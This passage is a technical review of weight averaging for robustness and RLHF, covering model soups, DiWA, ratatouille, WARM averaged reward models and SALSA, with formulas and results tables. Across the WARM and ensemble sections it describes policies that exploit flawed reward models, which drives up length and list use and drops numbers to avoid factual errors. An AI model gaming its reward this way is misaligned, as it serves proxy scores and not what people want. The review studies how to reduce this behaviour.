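Developers who fine-tune a model usually train many versions with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the strength of image alterations). They keep only the version with the best validation accuracy. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of these versions instead. All the versions started from the same pre-trained weights, so the work tests averaging across different training runs but not across different initialisations.

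The uniform soup averages every model. The greedy soup selects its members:

1. Sort the models by accuracy on held-out images (for ImageNet, about 2% of the training set).
2. Start the soup with the most accurate model.
3. Average the next model with those already in the soup, giving each an equal share, and measure the accuracy of the result.
4. Keep the new model if accuracy does not fall, and discard it otherwise.
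5. Go on to the next model until none is left.

A greedy soup can never score below its best member on the held-out images, though it can on other data.

In the main experiment, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 72 copies of CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet. CLIP is a model that OpenAI pre-trained on pairs of images and captions. The researchers tested the results on ImageNet and on five shifted datasets, which contain the same kinds of objects in, for example, sketches or unusual photographs. These are the accuracies in per cent:

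| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Single model with the best ImageNet accuracy | 80.38 | 47.83 |
| Uniform soup | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Greedy soup | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Prediction ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy prediction ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The greedy soup kept only 5 of the 72 models. It beat the best single model by 0.65 points on ImageNet and 2.9 points on the shifted sets. The uniform soup did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet but gained more than the greedy soup on the shifted sets. Prediction ensembles did better on ImageNet, but they have to run several networks for each image, and the greedy ensemble trailed the greedy soup by 1.3 points on the shifted sets.

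A larger experiment used 58 fine-tuned copies of ViT-G, a Google image model. The greedy soup kept 14 of them and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record in 2022. The single model that did best on the held-out images scored 90.72%. On the shifted sets, the soup averaged 85.02%, compared with 84.38% for that model and 84.33% for a greedy prediction ensemble. Wortsman and colleagues also tried choosing the best single model separately for each test, which gives single models an unfair advantage, but this raised their average on the shifted sets only to 84.68%.

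The gains were smaller for text. With 32 fine-tuned copies of a model per task, greedy soups of BERT raised scores on two of four classification tasks, by 0.7 and 0.5 points, and left the other two unchanged. Soups of T5 raised scores on all four, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

Soups failed mostly with members trained at high learning rates. These models had moved far from the pre-trained weights and could have a barrier between them. They were also less accurate, so the greedy procedure tended to leave them out. Selection did not fix a second shortcoming, which concerned calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate. Ensembling the predictions of 20 models that differed only in their random seeds improved calibration, but averaging their weights did not. In the earlier test on MNIST, Ainsworth and colleagues did see better calibration after merging, but each of their networks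 had seen only half of the data.

Wortsman and colleagues also worked out when a soup of two models should beat an ensemble of the same two. Let α be the share of one model in the mixture. The difference in loss is approximately

L_soup − L_ens ≈ ½ α(1−α) · ( −L″ + β² V )

Here L″ is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the models, and β is a scaling factor that calibrates the soup's confidence. V measures how much the two models' outputs differ, as a variance across the classes to which the soup gives substantial probability. L″ is positive where the loss curves upward, as in a basin, and this favours the soup. The V term always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the models nearly agree or the soup is confident. With L″ = 0.8, β²V = 0.4 and equal weighting of the two models, the soup's loss is 0.05 lower than the ensemble's. The approximation tracked the measured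 differences well except at the highest learning rate, where the models were too far apart.

### Why averaging helps out of distribution

The CLIP soups gained several times more on the shifted sets than on ImageNet. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation for this that starts from the statistics of ordinary averages.

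Suppose that a model's prediction for some image would vary from one training run to the next, with variance σ². Take M such predictions, with a correlation of ρ between any two. The variance of their mean contains M variances and M(M−1) covariances, all divided by M²:

( Mσ² + M(M−1)ρσ² ) / M² = σ²( ρ + (1−ρ)/M )

For σ² = 1, ρ = 0.5 and M = 4, this gives 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so averaging four models removes 37.5% of the variance. Averaging twenty models reduces the variance to 0.525, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5. Lowering the correlation by making the models more diverse can help more than adding models, since four models with ρ = 0.2 already reach 0.4.

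For the model with averaged weights, Ramé and colleagues derive the expected squared error as

bias² + var/M + ((M−1)/M) · cov + O(Δ²)

The two middle terms are again the variance of the mean, with the covariance written as cov instead of ρσ². The bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all possible training runs. All the runs share this bias, so averaging does not reduce it.

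The last term is the approximation error from averaging weights instead of outputs, where Δ is the distance from the average to the farthest member. Members must behave differently to reduce the covariance but have similar weights to reduce Δ. In practice, Ramé and colleagues required only linear mode connectivity between the members, which is a looser condition than similar weights.

The formula explains the larger gains out of distribution if variance is larger there, because averaging then has more variance to remove. Training data constrain a model's predictions near the training images, but farther away, predictions from different runs can differ more. Ramé and colleagues prove a version of this for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions. In their result, the variance rises with a measure of the distance between the training and test images.

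However, this applies only when the images change and the correct rule for labelling them stays the same. Weight averaging failed on ColoredMNIST, where the training data contain a misleading pattern. A digit's colour predicts its label during training, but the relationship reverses in the test. Models that have learned to rely on colour all make the same mistake, so the error is a bias. The five reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues, which all favoured lists, had much the same problem. Averaging is therefore a poor defence against reward hacking when all the members misjudge the same feature in the same direction.

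Ramé and colleagues tested their method, DiWA, on DomainBed, a benchmark of five image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as art, clip art, product pictures and photographs, and the model is always tested on a domain it did not see in training. They took a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it 20 times with different hyperparameters. The run with the best validation accuracy had a mean accuracy of 65.6% on the unseen domains. Combining the predictions of all 20 runs gave 67.2%, and averaging their weights gave 67.6%. Averaging the weights of 60 runs, made with three different splits of the data, gave 68.0%.

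On the art domain of one dataset, averages of models from separate runs gradually became more accurate than averages of checkpoints from one well-performing run as the number of members rose to 60. Mixing three training objectives among the members raised the art accuracy further, from 67.3% to 68.4%. But with too much diversity, from extreme hyperparameters or output layers that started from different weights, the average could do worse than its members.

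On photographs of wild animals, the uniform average's score depended on how the output layer was initialised. When the researchers started this layer from random values, the average scored 48.9% and the ensemble scored 51.0%. When they trained the layer on the pre-trained features before fine-tuning the whole network, the average rose to 51.4%, while the ensemble barely changed, at 50.8%. Some of the runs with a random output layer may have made usable predictions but ended with weights too far apart to average well.

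### Model ratatouille

All the members of a soup start from the same weights, which limits their diversity. Ramé, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Model Ratatouille*, dropped this requirement but kept the common ancestor. Their members begin the target task from different initialisations, all descended from one pre-trained network:

1. Take a pre-trained network.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy on each of several auxiliary tasks, or download copies that other people have already fine-tuned.
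3. Give every copy the same new output layer, which has already learned the target task on the features of the original pre-trained network.
4. Fine-tune each copy on the target task.
5. Average the results, with either the uniform or the greedy procedure.

On DomainBed, Ramé and colleagues used the other four datasets as auxiliary tasks. For each target, four of the 20 runs started from each auxiliary task and the last four directly from ImageNet. A soup of 20 runs that all started from ImageNet served as the comparison. These are the accuracies on unseen domains, in per cent:

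| | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, uniform | 88.7 | 78.4 | 72.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 67.6 |
| Ratatouille, uniform | 89.5 | 78.5 | 73.1 | 51.8 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Soup, greedy | 88.0 | 78.5 | 71.5 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Ratatouille, greedy | 90.5 | 78.7 | 73.4 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 67.9 |

With uniform averaging, different starting points improved the mean by half a point. Most of the improvement came from PACS and OfficeHome, where the gains were several times the variation between data splits. On TerraIncognita, the wildlife photographs, the gain of 0.4 was within that variation. With 60 runs instead of 20, the advantage over a soup shrank to 0.3 points.

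The greedy version did badly on TerraIncognita. It selects members by their accuracy on images from the training domains, which Ramé and colleagues found does not predict accuracy on unseen domains well. It selected only a few runs, so the average lost much of its diversity. Developers of reward models or policies could have the same problem if they choose members by their performance on ordinary validation data.

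The auxiliary training helped little without the final averaging. Selecting the best single run after auxiliary training gave 65.6%, the same as selecting the best ordinary run. Fusing, which averages the auxiliary models and then fine-tunes from that average, reached only 65.8%. Ramé and colleagues argue that fusing averages too early and destroys the models' diversity before the target task can benefit from it.

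They also measured diversity directly, on the art domain of OfficeHome. Models with different starting points made mistakes on different images more often than models with a shared starting point, and this difference persisted through all 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. When some models started from a network trained on ImageNet and others from one also trained on DomainNet, an even mix gave the most accurate average.

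This works only if the networks remain linearly connected after two rounds of separate training. Ramé and colleagues expected two networks fine-tuned on different auxiliary tasks to be linearly connected on the target task, and to remain so after fine-tuning on it, which was usually the case. To look for failures, they used RxRx, a medical image dataset very different from ImageNet's photographs, as an auxiliary task. Fine-tuning one of the networks on RxRx first could still help on OfficeHome, but the networks were not linearly connected on TerraIncognita or on Camelyon, another medical dataset. They conclude that either the auxiliary task or the target task must be similar enough to the pre-training task. Linear connectivity also failed in one domain of VLCS, where no medical images were involved.

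Ratatouille is probably the most direct evidence that different initialisations can improve a weight average, provided they all come from the same model. Its experiments use a ResNet-50 for image classification. WARM later applied the idea to reward models, initialising them from several checkpoints of one SFT run.

### Later tests of model soups

The soup and ratatouille results date from 2022, and later work has narrowed the conclusions they support. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) reused 70 of the CLIP models that Wortsman and colleagues had released. They list 81.0% on ImageNet and 50.7% on the shifted sets for the greedy soup. These figures match the original ones truncated to one decimal, so they may not be new measurements.

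The most robust of the 70 single models scored 50.67% on the shifted sets, practically the same as the greedy soup, but only 78.11% on ImageNet. A developer could not have identified it without the shifted tests. The model with the best ImageNet accuracy scored 47.96% on the shifted sets, and the least robust model scored 36.71%, far below the 46.2% of the model from which fine-tuning started. Much of a soup's value may be that it reduces the risk of choosing a model with poor robustness.

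Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also merged every pair of the 70 models and compared each merged model with the better of its two members. A substantial share of the merged models did worse on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. The pairs that improved on both tended to have well-aligned task vectors, which means fine-tuning had moved their weights in similar directions. Wortsman and colleagues had found almost the reverse, that averaging two models helped more when the angle between their task vectors was larger.

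The two experiments differ in ways that could account for this. Wortsman and colleagues compared the average with the mean accuracy of its members, which is an easier target than the better member. And Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues did not use plain averaging for the pairs. They used Model Stock, which multiplies the averaged task vector by

λ = 2c / (1 + c)

in each layer, where c is the cosine of the angle between the two task vectors. For c = 0.8 the factor is 0.89, but for c = 0.1 it is only 0.18, which returns the layer most of the way to its pre-trained weights. Poorly aligned pairs are therefore bound to lose much of what they learned in fine-tuning. Better evidence for alignment comes from a variant of the greedy soup that admits a model only if its task vector is similar enough to those already in the soup. It performed about as well as the ordinary greedy soup without testing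 each candidate on held-out images.

MonoSoup, the method Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present, edits a single fine-tuned model. It splits each layer's task vector into strong and weak directions and shrinks the two by different amounts. They report that it matches or exceeds methods that need several models. Starting from the most robust of the 70 models, one version reached 51.60% on the shifted sets, above the greedy soup. But identifying that model requires the shifted tests, and a developer without them would start from the model with the best ImageNet accuracy. From there, the same version reached 80.03% on ImageNet and 49.95% on the shifted sets, below the greedy soup on both.

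MonoSoup's gains suggest that soups are robust for reasons besides error cancellation, because MonoSoup uses a single model, with no others to cancel its errors. Averaging also pulls a model back toward its pre-trained weights. If M task vectors have equal length and a cosine of c between each pair, the squared length of their mean is c + (1−c)/M times that of one member, the same expression as for the variance. With c = 0.5 and M = 4, the mean is about 0.79 times as long as a single task vector. A fair test of averaging should therefore include a single model whose task vector is shortened by the same factor.

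Language models show the same difference between shared and separate pre-training. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), weight averages of independently pre-trained models scored close to chance on benchmarks. In continued pre-training, where training resumes from an existing model, weight averages slightly outperformed prediction ensembles.

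## Reward models started from different checkpoints (WARM)

A reward model is usually a fine-tuned language model with a new output layer, so reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model should average about as well as fine-tuned classifiers do. Ramé and colleagues tested this in January 2024 with WARM (weight averaged reward models), which they call the first use of weight averaging in reward modelling. All the members share the same pre-training, but in one variant they start from different checkpoints of a single SFT run.

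### How a reward model's errors reach the policy

The RLHF objective has a known optimum:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

If the reward model scores a reply δ too high, the optimal policy makes that reply exp(δ/β) times as likely as it should be, relative to replies with correct scores. For δ = 0.2, the factor is about 7 when β = 0.1 and about 55 when β = 0.05. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it moves the policy in this direction.

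Best-of-N sampling has the same weakness, even though it involves no further training. The SFT policy generates N replies to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. A reply it overrates is likely to be selected, and a larger N makes such a reply more likely to appear.

Eisenstein and colleagues measured this by using one reward model to select the best of 64 summaries and other reward models to score the selected summary. With the largest reward models, a randomly chosen summary scored 0.67 on average. The selected summary scored 2.88 on the model used to select it, 2.63 on reward models with the same pre-training, and 2.35 on reward models with different pre-training. The apparent gain over a random summary was therefore about a quarter smaller when measured with separately pre-trained models, but models with the same pre-training showed only about half of that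 reduction.

In RLHF the problem grows during training because the policy's replies change. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models agreed less and less about how to rank those replies, especially when the KL penalty was weak. In one dialogue experiment with their smallest reward models, halving the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 let the policy exploit the reward model more, and the policy's score from a larger judge fell from 1.03 to −0.35.

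Ramé and colleagues trace these errors to two causes. The policy produces replies unlike those in the preference data, and the preference labels are noisy, partly because tired or confused labellers rely on simple cues such as length, bullet points and politeness. The researchers designed WARM to reduce errors from both causes without the extra computation of running several reward models.

### The WARM procedure

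1. Fine-tune a pre-trained language model on example responses, as in ordinary SFT.
2. Add an output layer that produces a single score. Train only this layer on the preference data, and give every member the same result.
3. Fine-tune M copies of the whole network on the same preference data. Each copy sees the data in its own order and uses slightly different hyperparameters.
4. Average the weights of the M copies.
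5. Use the average as the reward model, either to pick replies or to train a policy.

The hyperparameters vary only a little, so that the members stay linearly connected. The learning rate was 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random) was 5% or 10%. For the main experiments, Ramé and colleagues trained ten reward models and ranked them by accuracy on 92,000 out-of-distribution pairs of summaries. A WARM model with M members averages the weights of the top M. Adding members in ranked order worked better than adding them in random order.

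The ranking requires labelled pairs from outside the training distribution, which a developer may not have. But the ranking doesn't give WARM an unfair advantage in comparisons with a single reward model, because that model is the top-ranked of the same ten.

A weight average also avoids a problem with cautious ensembles. Reward scores have no fixed zero, so each reward model can add a different constant to its scores for a given prompt. These constants can distort the minimum or median of several scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty that pushes the scores of the two replies in each pair towards a sum of zero. A mean doesn't need this correction, because the averaged constant is the same for every reply to the prompt and doesn't change their order. A weight average of models whose weights are close together behaves much like a mean of their scores, so it shouldn't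 need the correction either.

### Baklava: starting from different SFT checkpoints

The Baklava variant starts the reward models from different checkpoints of the SFT run, whereas the basic version starts them all from the final one. Ramé and colleagues ran SFT for 12,000 steps and saved the model after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps. They fine-tuned reward models from these checkpoints, all with the same output layer, and averaged their weights. The name refers to the diamond shape of the method's diagram, in which the paths separate and meet again.

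Baklava is similar to model ratatouille but requires less extra training, because it needs no auxiliary tasks and takes its checkpoints from a run the developer has to do anyway. Its starting points are also much more alike, since a model at step 8,000 has already done two thirds of the same SFT run. Earlier checkpoints would make the members more diverse, but Ramé and colleagues warn that starting too early in the run would drastically reduce the reward model's accuracy.

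They compared weight averages with prediction ensembles for four pairs of reward models:

| What separated the two members | Setting in the test |
|---|---|
| Time within one reward-model run | 8,000 and 10,000 steps |
| Data order | Same configuration otherwise |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 and 0.00004 |
| SFT checkpoint (Baklava) | 8,000 and 12,000 steps |

The plotted accuracies for members, averages and ensembles all lie between about 75.8% and 76.5% on the out-of-distribution pairs, a range of about 0.7 percentage points. With 92,000 test pairs, the sampling error of a single accuracy is about 0.14 points, so the larger differences are probably not due to the choice of test pairs. But each row of the table comes from only one pair of models, so it is unclear how much the results would vary with new training runs.

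The curves support linear mode connectivity, since the averaged models were at least as accurate as interpolating between their members' accuracies would predict. Averaging two checkpoints from the same reward-model run gave the worst results. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off in which early checkpoints are less accurate and late ones are too similar. WARM therefore uses only the last checkpoint of each run.

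The safest conclusion about Baklava is that a modest difference in starting point does no harm. Ramé and colleagues also tried a two-member Baklava average in best-of-N sampling, scoring the chosen summaries with a larger "control" reward model. The control model's scores ranged from roughly 3 to 7 in these experiments. The Baklava average's scores differed from those of the best single reward model by less than 0.08 when one SFT policy wrote the summaries and by less than 0.2 when another did.

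The main experiments don't show how much Baklava contributes. Their ten reward models came from all three SFT checkpoints, and the top-ranked and third-ranked members started from different ones. Any average of three or more members therefore mixes different starting points with different data orders and, generally, different hyperparameters. An experiment would separate these effects if it averaged six members from one checkpoint and six from several, then compared the policies trained on each average.

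### Memorising fewer wrong labels

The variance argument for averaged classifiers is one reason to expect an averaged reward model to score unfamiliar replies better, but it applies equally to prediction ensembles. Ramé and colleagues claim that a weight-averaged model also memorises fewer label errors than an ensemble does.

To test this, they swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 25% of the training pairs. They then fine-tuned two reward models on the corrupted data, with the same configuration but different data orders, and compared their weight average with their ensemble:

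| Data | Accuracies plotted | Weight average compared with ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | 45% to 49% | Clearly lower |
| Training pairs with correct labels | 89.4% to 90.2% | Slightly lower |
| Held-out pairs of the same kind | 76.6% to 77.8% | Similar or slightly higher |
| Out-of-distribution pairs | 70.8% to 71.6% | Higher |

For the swapped pairs, "accuracy" means agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. The averaged model agreed with fewer wrong labels than the ensemble and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. Other pairs of reward models showed the same pattern. The averaged model's agreement with swapped labels was up to about 6 points lower than the ensemble's, while its accuracy on other data was at most about 2 points higher.

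Averaging the weights reduces memorisation of the swapped labels but leaves most of it in place. A reward model unaffected by the noise, with the same accuracy of about 77% as on the held-out pairs, would agree with only about 23% of the swapped labels. Averaging two reward models lowered agreement by a few points from nearly 50%. The labels were also swapped at random, and random mistakes are easier to average away because each run memorises different ones. A tired labeller who always prefers the longer answer makes the same mistake each time.

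### Why the weight average favours common features

Ramé and colleagues explain the result with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer selects features of the input, and the second turns them into a score. Let y be the correct label, 1 or −1, and let zⱼ be the direction that represents feature j. For each feature j, the input contains a nearly noiseless copy of y·zⱼ. In each training run, the first layer selects feature j (fⱼ = 1) with probability pⱼ and otherwise ignores it (fⱼ = 0).

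With unlimited training data, the best second layer is the sum of fⱼ·zⱼ over all features. The features are orthogonal, meaning that their directions are at right angles, so they don't interfere with one another. The score from one run is then

r(x) ≈ y · Σⱼ fⱼ · fⱼ · |zⱼ|²

One factor fⱼ comes from each layer. Since fⱼ is either 0 or 1, the product fⱼ·fⱼ is simply fⱼ.

An ensemble averages the finished scores. With infinitely many members, the mean of fⱼ is pⱼ:

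r_ens(x) ≈ y · Σⱼ pⱼ · |zⱼ|²

Weight averaging averages each layer before the layers are multiplied. The first layer then passes feature j with strength pⱼ, and the second gives it the weight pⱼ·zⱼ:

r_avg(x) ≈ y · Σⱼ pⱼ² · |zⱼ|²

If 90% of runs learn one feature and 10% learn another, equally strong feature, the ensemble weights them 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9. The weight average gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81. If the rare feature helped one run memorise wrong labels, the weight average almost removes it.

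The figure of 81 needs infinitely many members. With M members, the expected weight of a feature in the average is p² + p(1−p)/M, which gives a smaller effect:

| Members | Weight for p = 0.9 | Weight for p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 16 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.019 | 43 |
| Infinitely many | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 |

The derivation also assumes that feature j is in the same position in every run. This is reasonable for models derived from the same pre-trained network, but it fails for separately pre-trained networks, which can store the same feature in different units or along different axes.

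Real reward models have many layers, and Ramé and colleagues note that the same assumptions would give pᴸ for a network with L layers. For ten layers, the ratio in the example would be about 3.5 billion, and even the common feature would keep only 35% of its strength. These effects are hard to reconcile with their finding that weight averages and ensembles have almost the same accuracy. Fine-tuned copies probably share most of their features and differ in how strongly they represent them, so a feature is rarely just present or absent. Ramé and colleagues leave the analysis under weaker assumptions to future work. The formula is best read as explaining the direction of the effect, not its size.

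A feature that every run learns has p = 1, and both methods keep it at full strength. If all the reward models have learned to prefer longer summaries, averaging won't correct this error and may even make it relatively worse. Suppose half of the runs also learn a useful but difficult feature, such as checking a claim against the source. The ensemble then gives the length error twice as much weight as this feature, and the weight average gives it four times as much. Averaging favours the features that training finds reliably, which may not be the ones people want. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this limit, giving the example of reward models that all rely on length.

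### What happened to the policies

The accuracy differences in these tests are small, so the main evidence for WARM comes from the policies trained by reinforcement learning. Ramé and colleagues used TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with summaries. Their reward models were PaLM-XXS, a small version of Google's PaLM language model, and their policies were the somewhat larger PaLM-XS.

Ramé and colleagues used two models to evaluate the summaries. One was the control reward model, a PaLM-XS network with its own pre-training that reached 80.1% accuracy on the out-of-distribution pairs. The other was a much larger PaLM-L model, which they prompted to compare two summaries in both orders. Because PaLM-L had also produced the preference labels used to train the reward models, its comparisons measure how well a policy matches the AI labeller's preferences, and only indirectly how well it matches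 human preferences. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of labeller performed similarly to human labellers.

For best-of-N sampling, a PaLM policy generated 8 candidate summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and a T5 policy generated 1,000 for each of 1,000 posts. The control model scored the summaries WARM picked higher than those picked by the two best single reward models or by an ensemble of the two, and averaging six reward models worked better than averaging two. The AI labeller preferred WARM's picks to randomly chosen summaries in up to 92.5% of comparisons. WARM still performed best with 25% of the training labels swapped.

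Best-of-N keeps a policy close to the SFT policy, with a KL divergence of roughly log N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The reinforcement-learning runs reached KL divergences of several hundred. In those runs, the control score rose at first and then collapsed as the policies exploited their reward models. Averaging more reward models raised the peak score and delayed the collapse, at least up to six models.

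The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps on the weight average of six reward models. The AI labeller preferred its summaries to those of the SFT policy in 99.8% of comparisons. In the paper's headline result, it won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. That result compares two policies at chosen points in training, but Ramé and colleagues report that WARM policies won over a large range of steps, even when only two reward models were averaged.

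Going from six members to ten delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect the peak did not rise because the last four members were the least accurate. The p² formula predicts a gain from more members only if the new ones are as good as the old. The extra four therefore add little for a developer who stops training early, but the delay may be useful to one who can't tell when hacking begins.

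WARM worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single reward model did, because the policy could move farther from its starting point before reward hacking began. An experiment that uses the same penalty for both could therefore understate WARM's benefit, or exaggerate it if the penalty suits WARM. Ramé and colleagues tried three penalty values.

The WARM paper's comparison with prediction ensembles is weaker. It tested ensembles of only two models, citing the compute required, so it did not compare its six-model weight average with an ensemble of the same size. With two models each, WARM did better, and the policies trained with the ensemble showed early reward hacking. These experiments do not show whether an ensemble of six would have matched WARM.

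In the best-of-N tests with the T5 policy, the second-ranked reward model picked better summaries than the top-ranked one, which complicates the selection of members. Later studies found similar discrepancies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, concludes that accuracy predicts success in best-of-N sampling well, but is necessary rather than sufficient for good RLHF, which also depends on the training set-up. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a single reward model with a pairwise accuracy of 0.828 led to different win rates depending on which language model it was used to train.

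*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out a judgement, reports that the most accurate judge on a fixed test is not necessarily the best one for training a policy. The results also depended on when the policy was measured. A policy trained with one specially trained judge peaked at a rating of 803 but had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy trained with the corresponding off-the-shelf judge was rated 542. Small accuracy gains like those in the WARM tests are therefore poor evidence by themselves that a policy will improve, and WARM's reinforcement-learning results deserve more weight.

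### Separate pre-training helps, but plain averaging can't use it

WARM's reward models start to differ only after pre-training, which may leave much of the possible diversity unused. When Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to pick summaries, separate pre-training improved an ensemble more than separate fine-tuning did. The advantage was smaller on dialogue with 32 candidates per prompt, where an ensemble with different pre-training seeds raised the win rate by 3.7 points over a single reward model and one with different fine-tuning seeds raised it by 2.6. In evaluations by a prompted PaLM-2 model that had not seen the preference data, separate pre-training was again better for summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on dialogue.

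They also trained policies against these ensembles. The following scores come from a larger T5 judge, for summarisation policies trained with the weakest KL penalty and the mean of five reward models:

| Size of each reward model | Single | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million weights | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
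| 3 billion weights | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Separate pre-training made a clear difference for the two smaller sizes. At 3 billion weights, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same at this penalty. The scores don't show how far each policy had moved from the SFT model, and Eisenstein and colleagues judge the ensembles by the trade-off between score and KL divergence. Separate pre-training consistently did better on that measure. Outright hacking was also rarest with separate pre-training and occurred only with the smallest reward models.

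All five members could still share an error. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this in summarisation as well as in the dialogue policy's lists. Summaries doubled in length during RLHF, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. When they rewarded factual accuracy instead, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors. Ensembles helped little on that task, and pre-training the members separately added almost nothing.

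They suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data. RLHF can push a policy into regions where every reward model extrapolates wrongly in the same direction. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes the same point about ensembles that have no extra information about unfamiliar responses, and classifies WARM as a more efficient ensemble method.

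Even models from different companies may not be diverse enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen language model on maths problems and rewarded it with the average log-probability that four evaluators gave to the answer "Yes" when assessing a solution. The evaluators were the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging made the reward smoother, but with longer training the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This setup is only loosely comparable to WARM, because one evaluator was the model in training and none was a reward model trained on human preferences, but the result does show that separate pre-training doesn't guarantee independent errors.

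Recent theory fits these results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model is close enough to the true reward on the starting model's replies, a policy optimised for it also does well on the true reward. It also derives how fast the average of several reward models converges when each is a random draw from the possible training runs. Adding more reward models only brings the average closer to the mean over all such runs, so any error in that mean remains. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise separates the existence of reward hacking from the narrower question of when averaging evaluators can reduce it, and notes that evaluators with different pre-training still share some failures.

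WARM can't simply adopt the more diverse ensemble members. Ramé and colleagues list as an advantage of prediction ensembles that they can combine different architectures and pre-trainings, and Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM averages only reward models with the same pre-training. Matching the units and axes of separately pre-trained networks removes much of the barrier between them, but Theus and colleagues still found a substantial barrier between two small language models after matching.

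A compromise would be to average the weights of reward models that share a pre-training run, then ensemble the averages. With five pre-trained models and five reward models fine-tuned from each, a developer would combine the scores of five averaged models. This would take 5 forward passes per reply, compared with 25 for a full ensemble and 1 for WARM. It would keep the diversity from both pre-training and fine-tuning, and the developer could still measure some of the disagreement between models, but it would require several pre-training runs. Eisenstein and colleagues have published their 15 pre-trained T5 models, so researchers could test this, or try matching and averaging models from different pre-training runs, without pre-training new ones.

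### Averaged reward models since 2024

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google trained the chat versions of its open-weight Gemma 3 models with improved versions of several methods, including WARM. The rewards came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running generated code, and from checking answers to maths problems. This extends WARM from AI-labelled summaries to general assistants and human labels. However, it is weak evidence about the effect of averaging, because Google changed many parts of the training recipe at once.

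Researchers also use WARM as a standard baseline. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares its method with a six-member WARM average and with prediction ensembles of five, which are much closer in size than those in the original experiments. *UMM-RM* (2025) applies merging to mixture-of-experts reward models, in which a network contains several specialised parts. According to the paper, these models generally need more computation because they have to route each input among the parts, which is the kind of overhead that merging can avoid.

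A less favourable test concerns reward models for generated images. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) asked whether merging could restore visual reasoning that a model loses when developers fine-tune it on preferences. The members here are a fine-tuned reward model and the vision-language model it started from, not two reward models:

φ_merged = (1−λ)·φ_base + λ·φ_ft

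On preference pairs, the mixtures were more accurate than interpolating between the accuracies of the two end points would predict, so linear mode connectivity held. But the unmerged reward model, at λ = 1, was the most accurate. On the tests of visual understanding, merging did not improve results and linear mode connectivity failed.

Averaging has less to gain in this set-up than in WARM, because the base model had no preference training and there were no independent reward-model errors to cancel. The result matters for anyone who hopes averaging will protect a reward model's wider abilities. The line between the two sets of weights was well behaved on the fine-tuning task but not on another task, even though one model was fine-tuned directly from the other.

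## An average of two fine-tuned models as the reference policy (SALSA)

WARM averages the reward model. The reference policy can also be an average, and this costs less, because it takes only one extra SFT run. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *SALSA*, tested the idea in work done mostly at Apple. A workshop at the NeurIPS conference accepted the paper under another title, *Model Soup for Better RLHF*. The method has four steps:

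1. Fine-tune two copies of one pre-trained language model on the same example conversations, with different random seeds. This gives two SFT models, π_ref and π_other.
2. Average their weights: θ_soup = (1−α)·θ_ref + α·θ_other, normally with α = ½.
3. Train a reward model on preference data in the usual way.
4. Start the policy from π_ref and train it by reinforcement learning, but penalise it for departing from π_soup.

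The two SFT models have the same initialisation, because both start from identical weights and neither needs a new output layer. π_soup is therefore an ordinary model soup with two members.

The ordinary loss and the SALSA loss, both of which training tries to lower, are

−r(x, y) + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

−r(x, y) + β · KL( π ‖ π_soup )

Chegini and colleagues call the ordinary method PPO, after proximal policy optimisation, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that both methods use.

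### What the new reference changes

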